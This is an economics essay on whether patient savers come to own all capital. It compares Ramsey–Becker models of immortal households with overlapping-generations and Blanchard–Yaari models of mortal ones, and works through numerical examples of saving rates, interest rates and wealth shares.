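# Finite lifetimes and overlapping generations as a limit on patient accumulation

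## Why the most patient owner might end up with everything

In the theory of economic growth, more patient people become wealthier because they care more about the future, so they save more and can also save the returns. If the owners in a simple growth model live forever and differ only in patience, the most patient one ends up with all the capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other assets that help to produce things. Models in which people grow old and die, and new people start with only their future wages, generally have a different outcome. The difference matters for any owner that could keep saving for longer than a human life, such as a charitable endowment.

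### The discount rate and the interest rate

The discount rate, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future well-being. An agent here is any person, family or institution that decides how much to save. A patient agent has a low discount rate. At a rate of 1 percent, well-being fifty years from now counts for about 61 percent as much as the same well-being today, compared with about 14 percent at a rate of 4 percent.

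The interest rate, r, is the yearly return on capital after inflation. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) distinguishes it from the rate at which a person discounts future well-being. Anyone who can borrow and lend at 3 percent must value £1 today and £1.03 in a year equally, however patient they are, because they can swap one for the other. People differ in how they weigh well-being at the two dates, and an extra pound adds less to well-being when a person is already spending a lot.

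Suppose the interest rate, r, is 3 percent and an agent's discount rate, ρ, is 1 percent. If she gives up £1 of spending now, she gets £1.03 next year, and she discounts next year's well-being by only 1 percent, so she gains by saving. She keeps saving more until next year's spending is high enough, compared with this year's, that an extra pound is worth about 2 percent less to her then. An agent with a discount rate of 4 percent would bring spending forward instead. In Ramsey's equation, the value of an extra pound of consumption falls at the rate r − ρ each year, so consumption rises over time when r is above ρ and falls when r is below it.

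The arithmetic becomes very simple if well-being is the logarithm of consumption, an assumption that economists call log utility. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to what the agent already spends, so:

growth rate of consumption = r − ρ

A log-utility agent who lives forever and can borrow freely also spends a fixed fraction ρ of total wealth each year. Total wealth is financial assets plus human wealth, which is the present value of the agent's future earnings. Total wealth earns r and loses ρ to spending, so it too grows at r − ρ.

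A type means all the agents who share a discount rate. If one type has a discount rate of 1 percent a year and another has 4 percent, the patient type's consumption grows at r − 1 percent and the impatient type's at r − 4 percent. These growth rates differ by 3 percentage points whatever the interest rate r is, so the ratio of the patient type's consumption to the impatient type's grows by about 3 percent a year.

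But the interest rate changes, because it depends on how much everyone wants to save. If total consumption stays constant, one type's consumption can rise only by as much as the other's falls. With log utility, this makes the interest rate an average of the two discount rates, weighted by each type's share of consumption. The numbers below start from equal consumption.

| Year | Patient type's consumption per unit of the impatient type's | Patient type's share of consumption | Interest rate |
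|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 82% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 95% | 1.1% |
| 150 | 90 | 99% | 1.0% |

After 150 years the split is about 99 to 1. By then the patient type has almost stopped growing, because its own saving has driven the interest rate down to its discount rate. It still gains share because the impatient type keeps shrinking, now at close to 3 percent a year.

### From Ramsey's two classes to Becker's single owner

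Most of Ramsey's paper concerns how much a nation should save, but at the end he considers families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. He assumes that families cannot survive below a certain income, and that above a higher level, which he calls bliss, more money adds nothing to well-being. He then looks for an equilibrium in which no family's spending changes. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate would keep raising its spending until it reached bliss, while one whose discount rate is above the interest rate would keep cutting back until it reached the minimum. In equilibrium, society would therefore be divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

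Ramsey's thrifty class can be large. It includes every family with a discount rate below the interest rate, because families at bliss have no reason to accumulate further and so do not crowd one another out. The improvident are poor because they have borrowed. Earlier in the paper, Ramsey describes how such an agent spends all its capital and then borrows until it can only just survive after paying the interest.

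If there is no bliss level of income, beyond which more isn't worth having, the thrifty class shrinks. Any family with a discount rate below the interest rate would keep raising its spending forever, which is impossible in equilibrium. The interest rate therefore has to fall until it equals the lowest discount rate in the economy.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, set out the model in full. A finite number of households live for ever. Each has a fixed discount rate and the same amount of labour to sell, and each correctly foresees future wages and interest rates. No household's capital can fall below zero, which means that nobody can borrow against future wages. One household is strictly more patient than all the others. Number the H households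 from the most patient to the least, and write k for the capital that each one holds. The economy then has exactly one steady state with any capital in it, a steady state being a condition in which shares and the interest rate no longer change:

r = ρ₁, and k₂ = k₃ = … = k_H = 0

The interest rate, after subtracting depreciation, settles at the lowest discount rate among households, and the most patient household ends up owning all the capital. It lives on its wage plus the return on that capital. Every other household spends exactly its wage.

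Mitra and Sorger proved that the economy reaches this steady state if time runs continuously, as it did in Ramsey's original model. Whatever the initial distribution of capital, the most patient household owns all of it after some finite time, and wages, interest and consumption converge to their steady-state values. For the version in which time moves in separate periods, economists had found equilibria that cycle forever or behave chaotically, and even an example in which the most patient household keeps returning to zero capital. But Becker and Foias showed in 1987 that in this version, too, every household except the most patient runs out of capital again and again, without end.

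None of this determines how long the process would take. Ramsey thought that even an economy in which everyone is equally patient might take centuries to reach equilibrium, or might approach it without ever reaching it. The assumptions therefore have to hold for a very long time.

The argument first requires the discount rate to stay the same. Ramsey took it as constant because successive generations would otherwise disagree about the same plan. If people discount the next fifty years steeply and later years gently, savers in 1928 will compare the year 2000 with the year 2050 at the gentle rate, while people alive in 2000 will compare the same two years at the steep one. In calculating what a nation should save, he also assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings and that no war or earthquake would destroy them. These assumptions are simplifications for a nation,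 but strong claims about a single family's fortune over 150 years.

The ban on borrowing also determines how poor the impatient become. In Becker's economy nobody can borrow against future wages, so everybody keeps a wage. Mitra and Sorger contrast this with an economy that Truman Bewley analysed in 1982, in which households can borrow against future wages and the consumption of all but the most patient goes to zero. Impatient households there spend their future wages in advance, then owe those wages to creditors when they come in. The two log-utility types in the table face no ban on borrowing either, which is why the impatient type's share keeps shrinking towards zero.

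### What it means to own everything

"Ending up with everything" can therefore refer to a share of capital, total wealth or consumption, and these shares can differ greatly.

In Becker's steady state, the patient household owns all the capital but accounts for only part of the economy's consumption. Suppose there is one household of each type, both supply equal labour, and a third of income after depreciation goes to owners of capital and two-thirds to workers. The patient household then consumes all the income from capital and half of the wages, or two-thirds of total consumption, and the impatient household consumes the other third for ever. Total wealth is divided in the same proportions, because the impatient household has human wealth even though it has no financial assets.

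With free borrowing the measures come apart differently. At the start of the table the two types consume the same amount, but the patient type spends 1 percent of its total wealth each year and the impatient type 4 percent. To consume equally, the patient type must have four times the total wealth, or 80 percent of the whole. Consumption understates its position. Its share of capital can even rise above 100 percent, because once the impatient type is in debt, the patient type owns the capital stock and the debts as well. (Had the two types started with equal total wealth instead, the patient one would have consumed only a fifth of the total at first, and would have needed about 46 years to draw level.)

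Consumption is the most demanding of the three tests of whether one owner has displaced the others, because it measures what people live on and not only what they own. In the strict sense, an owner dominates if their share of the economy's consumption tends to 100 percent.

The outcome also depends on whether the share is that of a type or of a single lineage, meaning one owner and the heirs or successors who receive the holdings. Suppose the patient type consists of a thousand families with equal fortunes. The type's share of consumption tends to 100 percent, but each family's share tends to 0.1 percent, because all their fortunes grow at the same rate. Becker's conclusion that there is a single owner depends on the assumption that one household is strictly more patient than all the others. If two households are equally patient and more patient than the rest, the steady state determines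 only their combined holdings.

The difference between types and lineages grows once people can die. A patient type can outlast all its current members as long as new patient people keep arriving, and its share of the economy may stay large even though no fortune lasts. New arrivals don't replenish a lineage, so its wealth lasts only if each holder passes it on or the owner never dies. Even then, its share tends to 100 percent only if the wealth grows faster than the rest of the economy.

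### Economies in which generations overlap

Just before introducing his two immortal classes, Ramsey described an economy without that division, in which people care nothing for their heirs. They begin working life with no capital and end it with none, having spent their savings on an annuity, which pays an income until death. Their discount rates still differ. A man whose discount rate is below the interest rate builds up capital when he is young and spends it before he dies. Others like him are at different stages of life, so together they hold a constant amount of capital. More impatient men may borrow in youth and repay later, and are then on average in debt. Patient people are richer than impatient ones in this economy, but their share does not grow from one generation to the next. The interest rate equals the discount rate of what Ramsey called the "marginal saver", someone who neither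 saves nor borrows except to provide for old age. The marginal saver need not be the most patient person in the economy.

Economists now analyse economies of this kind with overlapping-generations models, in which people of different ages trade with one another. HET Website's *Overlapping Generations* traces the idea to Maurice Allais in 1947 and, independently, to Paul Samuelson in 1958. In Samuelson's *An exact consumption-loan model of interest with or without the social contrivance* (1958), people start work at about twenty, work for about forty-five years and then spend fifteen in retirement. Lee (2019) explains in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics* that Samuelson ruled out capital and durable goods. People therefore could not store anything for old age and could trade only loans of consumption. Karl Shell later named the models,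 and he recalls in *Overlapping Generations* that he chose the name to stress their demographic structure.

Diamond's *National Debt in a Neoclassical Growth Model* (1965) added capital to the overlapping generations model. People in his model live for two periods. They work in the first and lend part of their wages to firms, then live in the second on what they lent plus interest. They leave no bequests. The economy goes on forever, and each period a new generation enters it owning nothing but its labour.

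This set-up differs from Becker's in several ways. People die, and they stop earning before they do, so even impatient people have a reason to save, and patient people eventually spend what they have. New people keep arriving with earnings but no inherited assets, and no existing owner provides for them. People also leave nothing to heirs, who might be less patient than their parents anyway. If the most patient people no longer end up with everything, any of these differences could be the reason.

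Other models change fewer things at a time. The perpetual-youth model keeps death but removes ageing, by giving everyone the same risk of death at every age. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, removes death too. Its agents live forever, but new ones keep entering with no assets. Depending on the economy, either the most patient agents own all the capital, as in Becker's model, or less patient agents also hold some. Ramsey's outcome is therefore not guaranteed even when every owner lives forever. It is an open question whether death, ageing, new arrivals, the wages they bring, or a change of preferences between generations prevents the most patient from owning everything in mortal economies.

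## Savers who live for two periods

In Diamond's two-period economy, people spend all their savings in retirement, so nobody holds wealth for longer than a lifetime. Suppose each period lasts thirty years, everyone earns the same wage, and half of each generation has a discount rate of 1 percent a year while the other half has a rate of 4 percent. The patient half then owns about 64 percent of the capital in every generation. If the two types instead lived forever and started with equal consumption, the patient type would have 99 percent of consumption after 150 years.

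### How much each type saves

A young person's discount factor, β (beta), is the weight she gives to well-being thirty years from now compared with well-being today. It is 1/1.01³⁰, or 0.74, for a patient person and 0.31 for an impatient one. If her wage is w and she has log utility, she chooses her spending in youth, c₁, and in old age, c₂, to maximise

log c₁ + β log c₂

Each pound that she saves becomes 1 + R pounds thirty years later, so c₂ = (1 + R)(w − c₁). Saving one more pound costs her 1/c₁ of well-being in youth and gains her β(1 + R)/c₂ in old age, as she values it when young. She saves until the cost equals the gain, which makes c₂ equal to β(1 + R)c₁. Putting this into her budget cancels the return and leaves

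savings = w × β/(1 + β)

Diamond gives a log-utility example in which savings likewise don't depend on the interest rate, and Econ-ARK's teaching notes, *The Diamond OLG Model*, show the algebra. A higher return makes each pound saved buy more in old age, which is a reason to save more. But it also means a person can save less and live equally well when she is old. With log utility, the two effects cancel exactly.

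The patient therefore save 0.74/1.74 of their wage, or 43 percent, and the impatient save 0.31/1.31, or 24 percent. To find the return on these savings, suppose again that a third of income goes to owners of capital, and that the population is constant and capital doesn't wear out. Income from capital is then half of total wages. The capital stock is what the previous generation saved, on average 33 percent of its wages. So capital earns about 150 percent over thirty years, or 3.1 percent a year.

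| For a wage of 100 | Patient person | Impatient person | Patient type's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending when young | 57 | 76 | 43% |
| Savings | 43 | 24 | 64% |
| Spending when old | 107 | 59 | 64% |

The old own all the capital, so the patient type's share of savings is also its share of capital. Counting young and old together, the patient type does about 55 percent of the consumption.

These shares never rise, because each generation starts with only its wages. The patient type's share of capital is 0.43/(0.43 + 0.24), or 64 percent. It depends only on the two saving rates, not on the wage, the interest rate or who owned the capital before. If one patient old man owned all the capital today, he would sell it and spend the proceeds before he died, and his type's share would be 64 percent one generation later.

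Compounding still favours patient people within each lifetime. A patient person spends 0.75 times as much as an impatient one when young and 1.8 times as much when old. The ratio grows by a factor of 2.4, as a gap of about 3 percentage points a year produces over thirty years. If the same people lived on, the ratio would grow by another factor of 2.4 over the next thirty years. But they die, and the ratio among the next generation's young is back to 0.75.

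Greater patience wouldn't change this very much. Someone who valued old age as much as youth would save half of her wage, and her type would own 68 percent of the capital. Even if patient people saved their whole wage and ate nothing until they were old, they would own only 81 percent. The share depends more on how many patient people there are. If they made up a tenth of each generation instead of half, they would own about 17 percent.

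The interest rate, 3.1 percent, is also much higher than the 1 percent at which it would settle in Becker's economy. Diamond's patient people would like to keep accumulating at 3.1 percent, but each has only one period's wage to save from and saves only for their own old age.

### Death and retirement

Diamond's savers both retire and die, and either might stop the patient from accumulating more. To separate the two effects, suppose that people still die after two periods but never retire, earning the same wage in both. They have less reason to save, so capital is scarcer and the interest rate rises to about 6 percent a year. Patient people now save about 33 percent of their first wage and impatient people only 10 percent. The patient type's share of capital rises from 64 to 76 percent.

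Retirement makes the distribution of capital more equal in this economy because it forces impatient people to save too. But patient people's share of capital is constant with or without retirement, because even those who never retire spend everything by the time they die, and the people who replace them start with only a wage.

Suppose instead that one person retires but never dies. She has savings, no earnings and a discount rate of 1 percent. With log utility she spends about 1 percent of her savings each year, so if the interest rate is 3.1 percent, her savings grow by about 2 percent a year. A patient enough retiree can therefore live off her assets without running them down. Diamond's patient savers run theirs down because they know they will die and have nobody to leave anything to.

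### Wealth over a longer life

With more than two periods, people approach death gradually, and this affects their saving long before they die. Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg developed this idea in the 1950s as the life-cycle hypothesis. Pay rises and falls over a lifetime, but people prefer fairly steady spending, so they save when they earn a lot and draw on their savings later.

Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, sets out a version by Krueger and Kubler with six age groups and log utility, in which only the youngest work. At a discount factor of 0.7 per period, people save 66 percent of what they have in the first period, 54 percent in the fourth, 41 percent in the fifth and nothing in the last. The fraction falls with age because fewer periods remain to provide for. Rearranging the formula gives the fraction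 of total wealth that a person with N periods left will spend now:

fraction spent = (1 − β)/(1 − βᴺ)

Diamond's young savers follow this rule with N = 2. With one-year periods, the rule gives the following rates for the two types.

| Years left to live | Patient person spends | Impatient person spends |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 60 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 7.1% |
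| 10 | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 21.6% |

An immortal impatient person spends almost four times as large a fraction of her wealth as an immortal patient one. With five years left to live, the two spend nearly the same fraction, because both must do nearly all their remaining spending in those years. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a patient person's total wealth starts to shrink about 42 years before she dies, when she may still be working.

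Her financial assets can keep growing for much of that time because she is turning future earnings into savings. Suppose that people work from 20 to 60 at constant pay and die at 80, and that the interest rate is 3 percent. The patient person at first spends only about half of her pay, and she reaches 60 with savings worth about 21 years of pay. The impatient person starts by borrowing a little and reaches 60 with about nine and a half years of pay. Both have nothing left at 80, so each person's wealth plotted against age forms a hump. Across all ages, the patient type owns about three-quarters of the assets, and that share is the same a century later.

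This pattern can also appear when people don't know when they will die. In *A life-cycle overlapping-generations model of the small open economy*, Heijdra and Romp (2008) found that households choose the typical life-cycle pattern of saving when their risk of death depends realistically on their age.

Many retired people, though, spend their savings much more slowly than the simple theory implies, and some die with most of them intact. Caution could explain part of this. A patient 70-year-old who was sure to die at 85 would spend 7.1 percent of her wealth this year. To be certain that her money would last until 100, she would plan for thirty years and spend 3.8 percent. At 3 percent interest, her savings would then barely fall at first, and if she died at 85, she would leave a large unintended bequest. Possible bills for long-term care are another reason to hold on to savings.

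Slow spending in old age doesn't by itself raise the patient type's share of capital from one generation to the next. Suppose the old in the two-period economy spent only their interest, and the government divided their estates equally among the young. If the young saved the same fractions as before, the patient would save 43 percent of their wage and inheritance combined, and the impatient 24 percent. There would be more capital, but the patient type would still own 64 percent of it. That share could keep growing only if estates went mainly to other patient people. So the objection matters a great deal if the old are saving for heirs who resemble them, and much less if they are saving in case they live to 100.

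### A patient country and an impatient one

The two types could also live in different countries. In *Time Preference and International Lending and Borrowing in an Overlapping Generations Model*, Buiter (1979) joined two of Diamond's economies that differ only in how patient their people are. Goods and capital move freely between the countries, but workers stay at home. Since capital goes wherever it earns more, both countries end up with the same interest rate, capital per worker and wage.

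With the numbers used above, and with equal and constant populations, the interest rate without trade would be 2.6 percent in the patient country and 3.9 percent in the impatient one. Once they trade, it is 3.1 percent in both. Buiter proved more generally that capital per worker settles between the levels the two countries would have had alone. In this example, half of the world's capital is in the patient country. Its residents own all of that and about 29 percent of the capital abroad, which gives them 64 percent of the world's total.

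The impatient country therefore pays interest to foreigners forever. If its population is growing, it also runs a permanent current account deficit, which means it spends more than its income every year and borrows the difference. Its debt grows only as fast as its population, so debt per worker stays constant. Each generation in the impatient country earns a wage, saves part of it and spends those savings before it dies. It can't spend its grandchildren's wages in advance, as an immortal impatient household that can borrow freely would.

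The impatient country can even gain from the arrangement. Its first young generation loses, because foreign savings lower the interest it earns on its retirement savings. But the foreign savings also give later workers more capital to work with, which raises their wages. Buiter found that in the steady state, people in the impatient country are always better off over their lifetimes than they would have been without trade. People in the patient country could be better or worse off in the long run.

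Even the permanent deficit depends on which assets people can hold. Weil (1989), in *Money, Time Preference and External Balance*, argued that in economies with money, differences in patience don't in general lead to long-run trade imbalances.

### What happens as lives get longer

If people run down their wealth because they are going to die, much longer lives should make the economy more like Becker's. Aiyagari (1987), in *Nonmonetary Steady States in Stationary Overlapping Generations Models With Long Lived Agents*, studied a sequence of economies in which people live longer and longer. They trade goods but have no capital, and they all share one positive discount rate. As lifespans increase, the interest rate in every equilibrium converges to that discount rate, which is also the interest rate when people live forever. A person's consumption at any given age converges to her permanent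 income, the constant amount she could afford to spend every year.

According to *Monetary and Fiscal Policy When People Have Finite Lives* (Farmer and Zabczyk 2019), Reichlin showed in 1992 that the result holds only if people's endowments, meaning their income apart from savings, stay above some minimum. A retirement with no such income would break that condition. Farmer and Zabczyk also modeled an economy with 62 generations alive at once and earnings that follow the American pattern. They found several steady states with different interest rates when people are reluctant enough to move consumption from one date to another. Longer lives don't remove the extra steady states, provided that earnings still rise and then fall with age.

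Everyone in Aiyagari's model is equally patient, so his theorem doesn't establish which discount rate the interest rate approaches when people have one of two. The interest rate can't stay far above the lower discount rate, because patient people's consumption would grow throughout their very long lives and eventually exceed everything the economy produced. The figures below are for a simple case with no capital, free borrowing, a constant population and the same income every year of adult life. Half of the people have a discount rate of 1 percent and the other half 4 percent.

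| Length of adult life | Interest rate | Patient type's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 2.4% | 55% |
| 150 years | 2.0% | 70% |
| 300 years | 1.5% | 83% |
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 94% |

For a given lifespan, each type's share of consumption is constant over time. The patient type gets most of the consumption when lives last for centuries, and its share approaches 100% as lifespans grow without bound. But even when people live 300 years, no single owner dominates. A patient person starts adult life spending about a quarter as much as an impatient person of her age and ends it spending about 2,000 times as much. When she dies, the patient person who replaces her starts again at about a quarter.

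Doubling everyone's lifespan would change these shares only moderately. A patient person with a discount rate of 1 percent spends 2.2 percent of her wealth a year when she has 60 years left. She would spend 1.4 percent if she had 120 years left and 1.0 percent if she were immortal. She would have to live for several centuries to save almost as an immortal person would.

If the population is constant, longer lives also mean fewer newcomers. When adult life lasts 60 years, about 1.7 percent of the population dies each year and is replaced by newcomers, who arrive with their future incomes. When it lasts 1,000 years, only 0.1 percent is replaced each year. The patient type's larger share in the long-lived economies could therefore come from fewer deaths or fewer newcomers.

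## A constant risk of death: the Blanchard–Yaari economy

The savers in the last tables know when they will die, and they spend faster as the date approaches. In the Blanchard–Yaari economy, everyone instead faces the same risk of death each year, whatever their age. Nobody has a known last year to plan for, so a patient person can keep accumulating wealth for as long as she lives. But when she dies, the person who replaces her starts with no savings, only future wages.

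The patient type's share of the economy is again constant. If half of all newcomers are patient, the patient type gets about 67 percent of consumption when adult life averages 50 years, and about 95 percent when it averages 1,000 years.

### Uncertain lifetimes and annuities

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied how much people should save if they don't know when they will die. A person who cares nothing for her heirs gets no well-being from money she hasn't spent at her death. She therefore gives each future year two weights, one for her impatience and one for the chance that she will be alive. If the death rate is a constant p, the combined weight on a year that is t years away is

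e^(−ρt) × e^(−pt) = e^(−(ρ + p)t)

The risk of death thus adds p to her discount rate, an idea Yaari credited to the economist Irving Fisher. If ρ is 1 percent and p is 2 percent, she plans as if her discount rate were 3 percent. If she were sure to be alive in fifty years, well-being then would count for 61 percent as much as well-being today. Because she has only a 37 percent chance of living that long, it counts for about 22 percent.

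If her savings earn 3 percent, she keeps her consumption constant, while an immortal person with the same patience would raise it by 2 percent a year. Someone with a discount rate of 4 percent would cut consumption by 1 percent a year if immortal and by 3 percent if mortal. The risk of death makes both types less patient by the same amount, so their consumption growth rates still differ by 3 percentage points.

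Annuities change this by raising the return on savings. Suppose that 1,000 people of the same age each hand £100,000 to an insurance company. At a death rate of 2 percent, about 20 of them die in the first year, and the company divides their £2 million among the survivors, who each get about £2,000 on top of their interest. This contract is a fair annuity. It pays the living p per unit of wealth each year and takes their estate at death, so their savings earn r + p for as long as they live.

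The same contract works in reverse for borrowers. An uninsured lender can't safely lend to someone who may die tomorrow with no assets, and Yaari's model doesn't allow anyone to die in debt. But if a borrower pays an extra p in interest on each unit of debt per year, the insurance company can cancel the debt when she dies and still break even.

A person with no heirs to provide for should put all her savings into fair annuities, because they pay more than ordinary savings while she is alive and she has no use for money afterwards. According to Milevsky, in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, Yaari was the first economist to bring annuities into the life-cycle model, while he was still a doctoral student. His conclusion depends on strict assumptions. As *Annuities and Individual Welfare* points out, his consumers are uncertain only about when they will die, they don't want to leave bequests,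 and the annuities are fair. Few real people turn all their savings into annuities, and those who don't usually leave something behind, so it matters who inherits it.

### Saving without growing old

Blanchard (1984), in *Debt, Deficits and Finite Horizons*, modeled an economy of such people to study government debt. Economists had struggled to add up the consumption of people of different ages, because the old spend a larger fraction of their wealth than the young. Diamond had avoided the problem by allowing only two ages. Blanchard allowed any age but assumed the same death rate, p, at all of them. Econ-ARK's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* explains that someone who has lived for a thousand years is then no more likely to die next year than someone born yesterday. Everyone can therefore expect to live another 1/p years, and everyone with the same discount rate spends the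 same fraction of total wealth.

A large cohort enters the economy at every moment and replaces the people who die, so the population is constant. Newcomers have no financial assets. Everyone earns the same wage, w, at every age, and buys fair annuities.

With log utility, consumption grows at the rate that savings earn minus the rate at which the person discounts the future. Annuities add p to the first and the risk of death adds p to the second:

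growth rate of consumption = (r + p) − (ρ + p) = r − ρ

This is the same growth rate as for an immortal person. The level is different. Her planned consumption grows at r − ρ, but she values future spending by discounting it at r + p, so each year's spending is worth less today than the year before's, by ρ + p. The present value of all her planned spending is therefore c/(ρ + p), where c is what she spends now. It must equal her total wealth, which gives

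c = (ρ + p) × total wealth

A patient person who faces a 2 percent death rate spends 3 percent of her total wealth each year, compared with 1 percent if she were immortal. An impatient person spends 6 percent instead of 4 percent.

Since wages also stop at death, people discount them at r + p, and the human wealth from a constant wage is

h = w/(r + p)

This doesn't depend on age, because everyone has the same remaining life expectancy. While a person is alive, her total wealth earns a return of r + p and she spends it at rate ρ + p, so it grows at r − ρ. A newcomer starts with h, and after u years she has h × e^((r − ρ)u).

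### Why a type's wealth stops growing

A single patient survivor gets richer without limit if r is above ρ. Her type doesn't. Write X for the average total wealth of the people in a type. Each year, survivors' wealth grows at r − ρ, a fraction p of the type's members die, and the same number of newcomers arrive with h each. So X changes each year by

(r − ρ)X − pX + ph

It stops changing when

X = p·h/(p + ρ − r)

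The type's long-run average wealth is finite only if r is below ρ + p. Otherwise, survivors' wealth grows at a rate at least as high as the death rate, and the average rises for ever.

With fair annuities, insurers pass the financial assets of the dead on to survivors, so death does not destroy the type's assets. The limit comes from how much mortal people spend. At an interest rate of 2.03 percent, for example, patient people spend 3 percent of their financial assets each year, but as a group they earn only 2.03 percent on them. (Each survivor earns 4.03 percent, but the extra 2 percent comes from the assets of people who died.) The assets would therefore shrink by about 1 percent a year if nobody saved from wages. Each patient person also spends 3 percent of her human wealth each year. This amounts to about 74 percent of her wage, so she saves the other 26 percent. That saving offsets the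 shrinkage when financial assets average about 26 or 27 years' wages.

Blanchard proved that if everyone has the same discount rate, the interest rate in a closed economy settles between ρ and ρ + p. It must be above ρ because people with a constant wage hold capital only if they spend less than their income when young, and they do that only if their consumption rises with age. It must be below ρ + p because otherwise people would want to hold more capital than the economy could maintain.

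This limit doesn't hold in an economy too small to affect the world interest rate. Blanchard showed that if the world rate is above ρ + p, total consumption rises forever. At a world rate of 4 percent, the patient type's consumption would grow by 1 percent a year without end, even though all its members die and newcomers start with nothing. Eventually, though, the country would own so much that its saving lowered the world rate. So mortality and newcomers limit the patient type only because accumulation also makes capital abundant, which lowers the interest rate.

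### The distribution of wealth within a type

People of the same type differ in wealth only because some have lived longer. Since total wealth grows at r − ρ from a starting value of h, a patient person has more than X when she has lived longer than log(X/h)/(r − ρ) years. The chance of surviving for u years is e^(−pu). Putting these together, the fraction of the type with total wealth above X is

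(h/X)^(p/(r − ρ))

This is a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people above a given level of wealth falls as a fixed power of that level. The power is called the Pareto exponent, and a lower exponent means more very large fortunes. *The Macroeconomics of Piketty* explains that any quantity that grows exponentially for an exponentially distributed time ends up with a Pareto distribution.

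The exponent is p/(r − ρ), the death rate divided by the growth rate of survivors' wealth. If it fell to 1, average wealth would be infinite. This is the same condition as before, r = ρ + p. Lecture notes from Queen's University (2020) derive a version with a growing population, in which the population growth rate is added to the death rate in the numerator. Newcomers then make up a larger share of the population and the very old a smaller one.

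The exponent determines a top group's share of wealth, a link that Jones emphasises for the top 1 percent of incomes in *Pareto and Piketty*. At an exponent of 1.9, the richest 1 percent of patient people own about 11 percent of their type's total wealth.

A tail like this can arise without patience. Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2016), in *The Distribution of Wealth in the Blanchard–Yaari Model*, found that uncertain lifetimes combined with investment risks that differ from person to person can produce a wealth distribution with Pareto tails at both ends. Large fortunes in a real economy may therefore come from lucky investments rather than patience.

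### Two types in one economy

The two types again have discount rates of 1 and 4 percent, and each makes up half of all newcomers. Everyone earns the same wage at every age and can borrow against future wages, and insurance repays any debt left at death. Owners of capital receive a third of output before depreciation, and capital wears out at 5 percent a year. Neither the population nor technology grows.

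The formula for X gives the average total wealth of each type at any interest rate. Subtracting human wealth leaves the financial assets that people want to hold, which must equal the capital stock:

K = ½(X of the patient + X of the impatient) − h

Firms use capital until its return after depreciation equals r. With these numbers, capital per worker is then w/(2(r + 0.05)). Only one interest rate satisfies both conditions.

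| Death rate | Expected adult life | Interest rate | Patient type's share of consumption | Patient type's assets, as a multiple of the capital stock | Pareto exponent of the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 2.03% | 67.2% | 1.9 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 100 years | 1.52% | 74.5% | 2.8 | 1.91 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1.05% | 94.6% | 6.1 | 1.86 |

In the first row, patient people together hold assets worth almost twice the capital stock because they lend to impatient people. The average patient person has financial assets worth 26.5 years' wages, and the average impatient person has debts of 12.3 years' wages. The capital stock is worth 7.1 years' wages per person.

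A newcomer's human wealth is worth about 25 years' wages. An impatient newcomer spends 6 percent of it in her first year, or about one and a half times her annual wage, while a patient one spends about three-quarters of her annual wage. If both survive, the patient person's consumption overtakes the impatient person's after 23 years, and the gap keeps widening. An impatient person who lives for centuries ends up paying almost her whole wage to her creditors.

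At a death rate of 2 percent, the interest rate in this economy would be 1.4 percent if everyone were patient and 4.5 percent if everyone were impatient. With half of each, it is 2.03 percent, much closer to the patient economy's rate because the patient own most of the wealth. As lives get longer, the interest rate in the mixed economy approaches 1 percent, the rate in Becker's economy.

The Pareto exponent hardly changes, even though people in the last row live 20 times as long as those in the first. Longer lives give patient people more time to get rich, but they also lower the interest rate, so getting rich takes longer. In every row, a patient person who lives exactly as long as expected dies with about 1.7 times a newcomer's total wealth. When lives are very long, impatient people spend nearly all their human wealth in advance, and patient people end up owning claims to it. There are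 equal numbers of each type, so an average patient person has her own human wealth and claims to about as much again from an impatient one. A Pareto distribution whose average is twice its lowest value has an exponent of 2. The capital stock raises the average slightly and brings the exponent down to about 1.9.

No single person dominates in any of these economies. If there are a million patient people and the death rate is 2 percent, the oldest has typically been an adult for about 690 years. Her total wealth is about 1,260 times a newcomer's but only 0.06 percent of the combined total wealth of all patient people. When she dies, her assets go to the other annuity holders.

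#### What changes the patient type's share

The patient type would not consume more if it were even more patient. If its discount rate were 0 instead of 1 percent, its share of total wealth would rise from 80 to 84 percent, but its share of consumption would fall from 67 to 63 percent. It would spend a smaller fraction of what it owns, and its extra saving would push the interest rate down to 1.05 percent. If its discount rate were 2 percent, its share of consumption would be 66 percent.

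The number of patient people matters more, though the effect is less than proportional. If a tenth of newcomers were patient, patient people would still get about 41 percent of consumption. In the two-period economy, a patient tenth owned only about 17 percent of the capital. A small patient group does better here because it faces a higher interest rate, 2.7 percent, and some of its members earn it for centuries. The Pareto exponent would fall to 1.15. The richest 1 percent of patient people, a thousandth of the population, would all have been adults for more than 230 years. They would have over half of the patient group's total wealth and about 30 percent of the whole population's.

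The results also depend on borrowing. If nobody could borrow, impatient people would spend all their wages, since they earn the same at every age and the interest rate is below their discount rate. At a death rate of 2 percent, the patient type would then own the whole capital stock, the interest rate would be 1.7 percent, and the patient would get about 56 percent of consumption. With Becker's immortal households, the same technology and equal numbers of each type, the patient would get 54 percent.

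A risk of death therefore does not by itself stop the patient type from owning all the capital. In Diamond's economy the impatient own some capital because they have to save for retirement, but in this economy nobody retires. Mortality does prevent that capital from concentrating in one household. With free borrowing, it also stops the patient type's share of consumption from rising to 100 percent, because each impatient newcomer arrives with wages that nobody has yet borrowed against.

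### Types that differ in their attitude to risk

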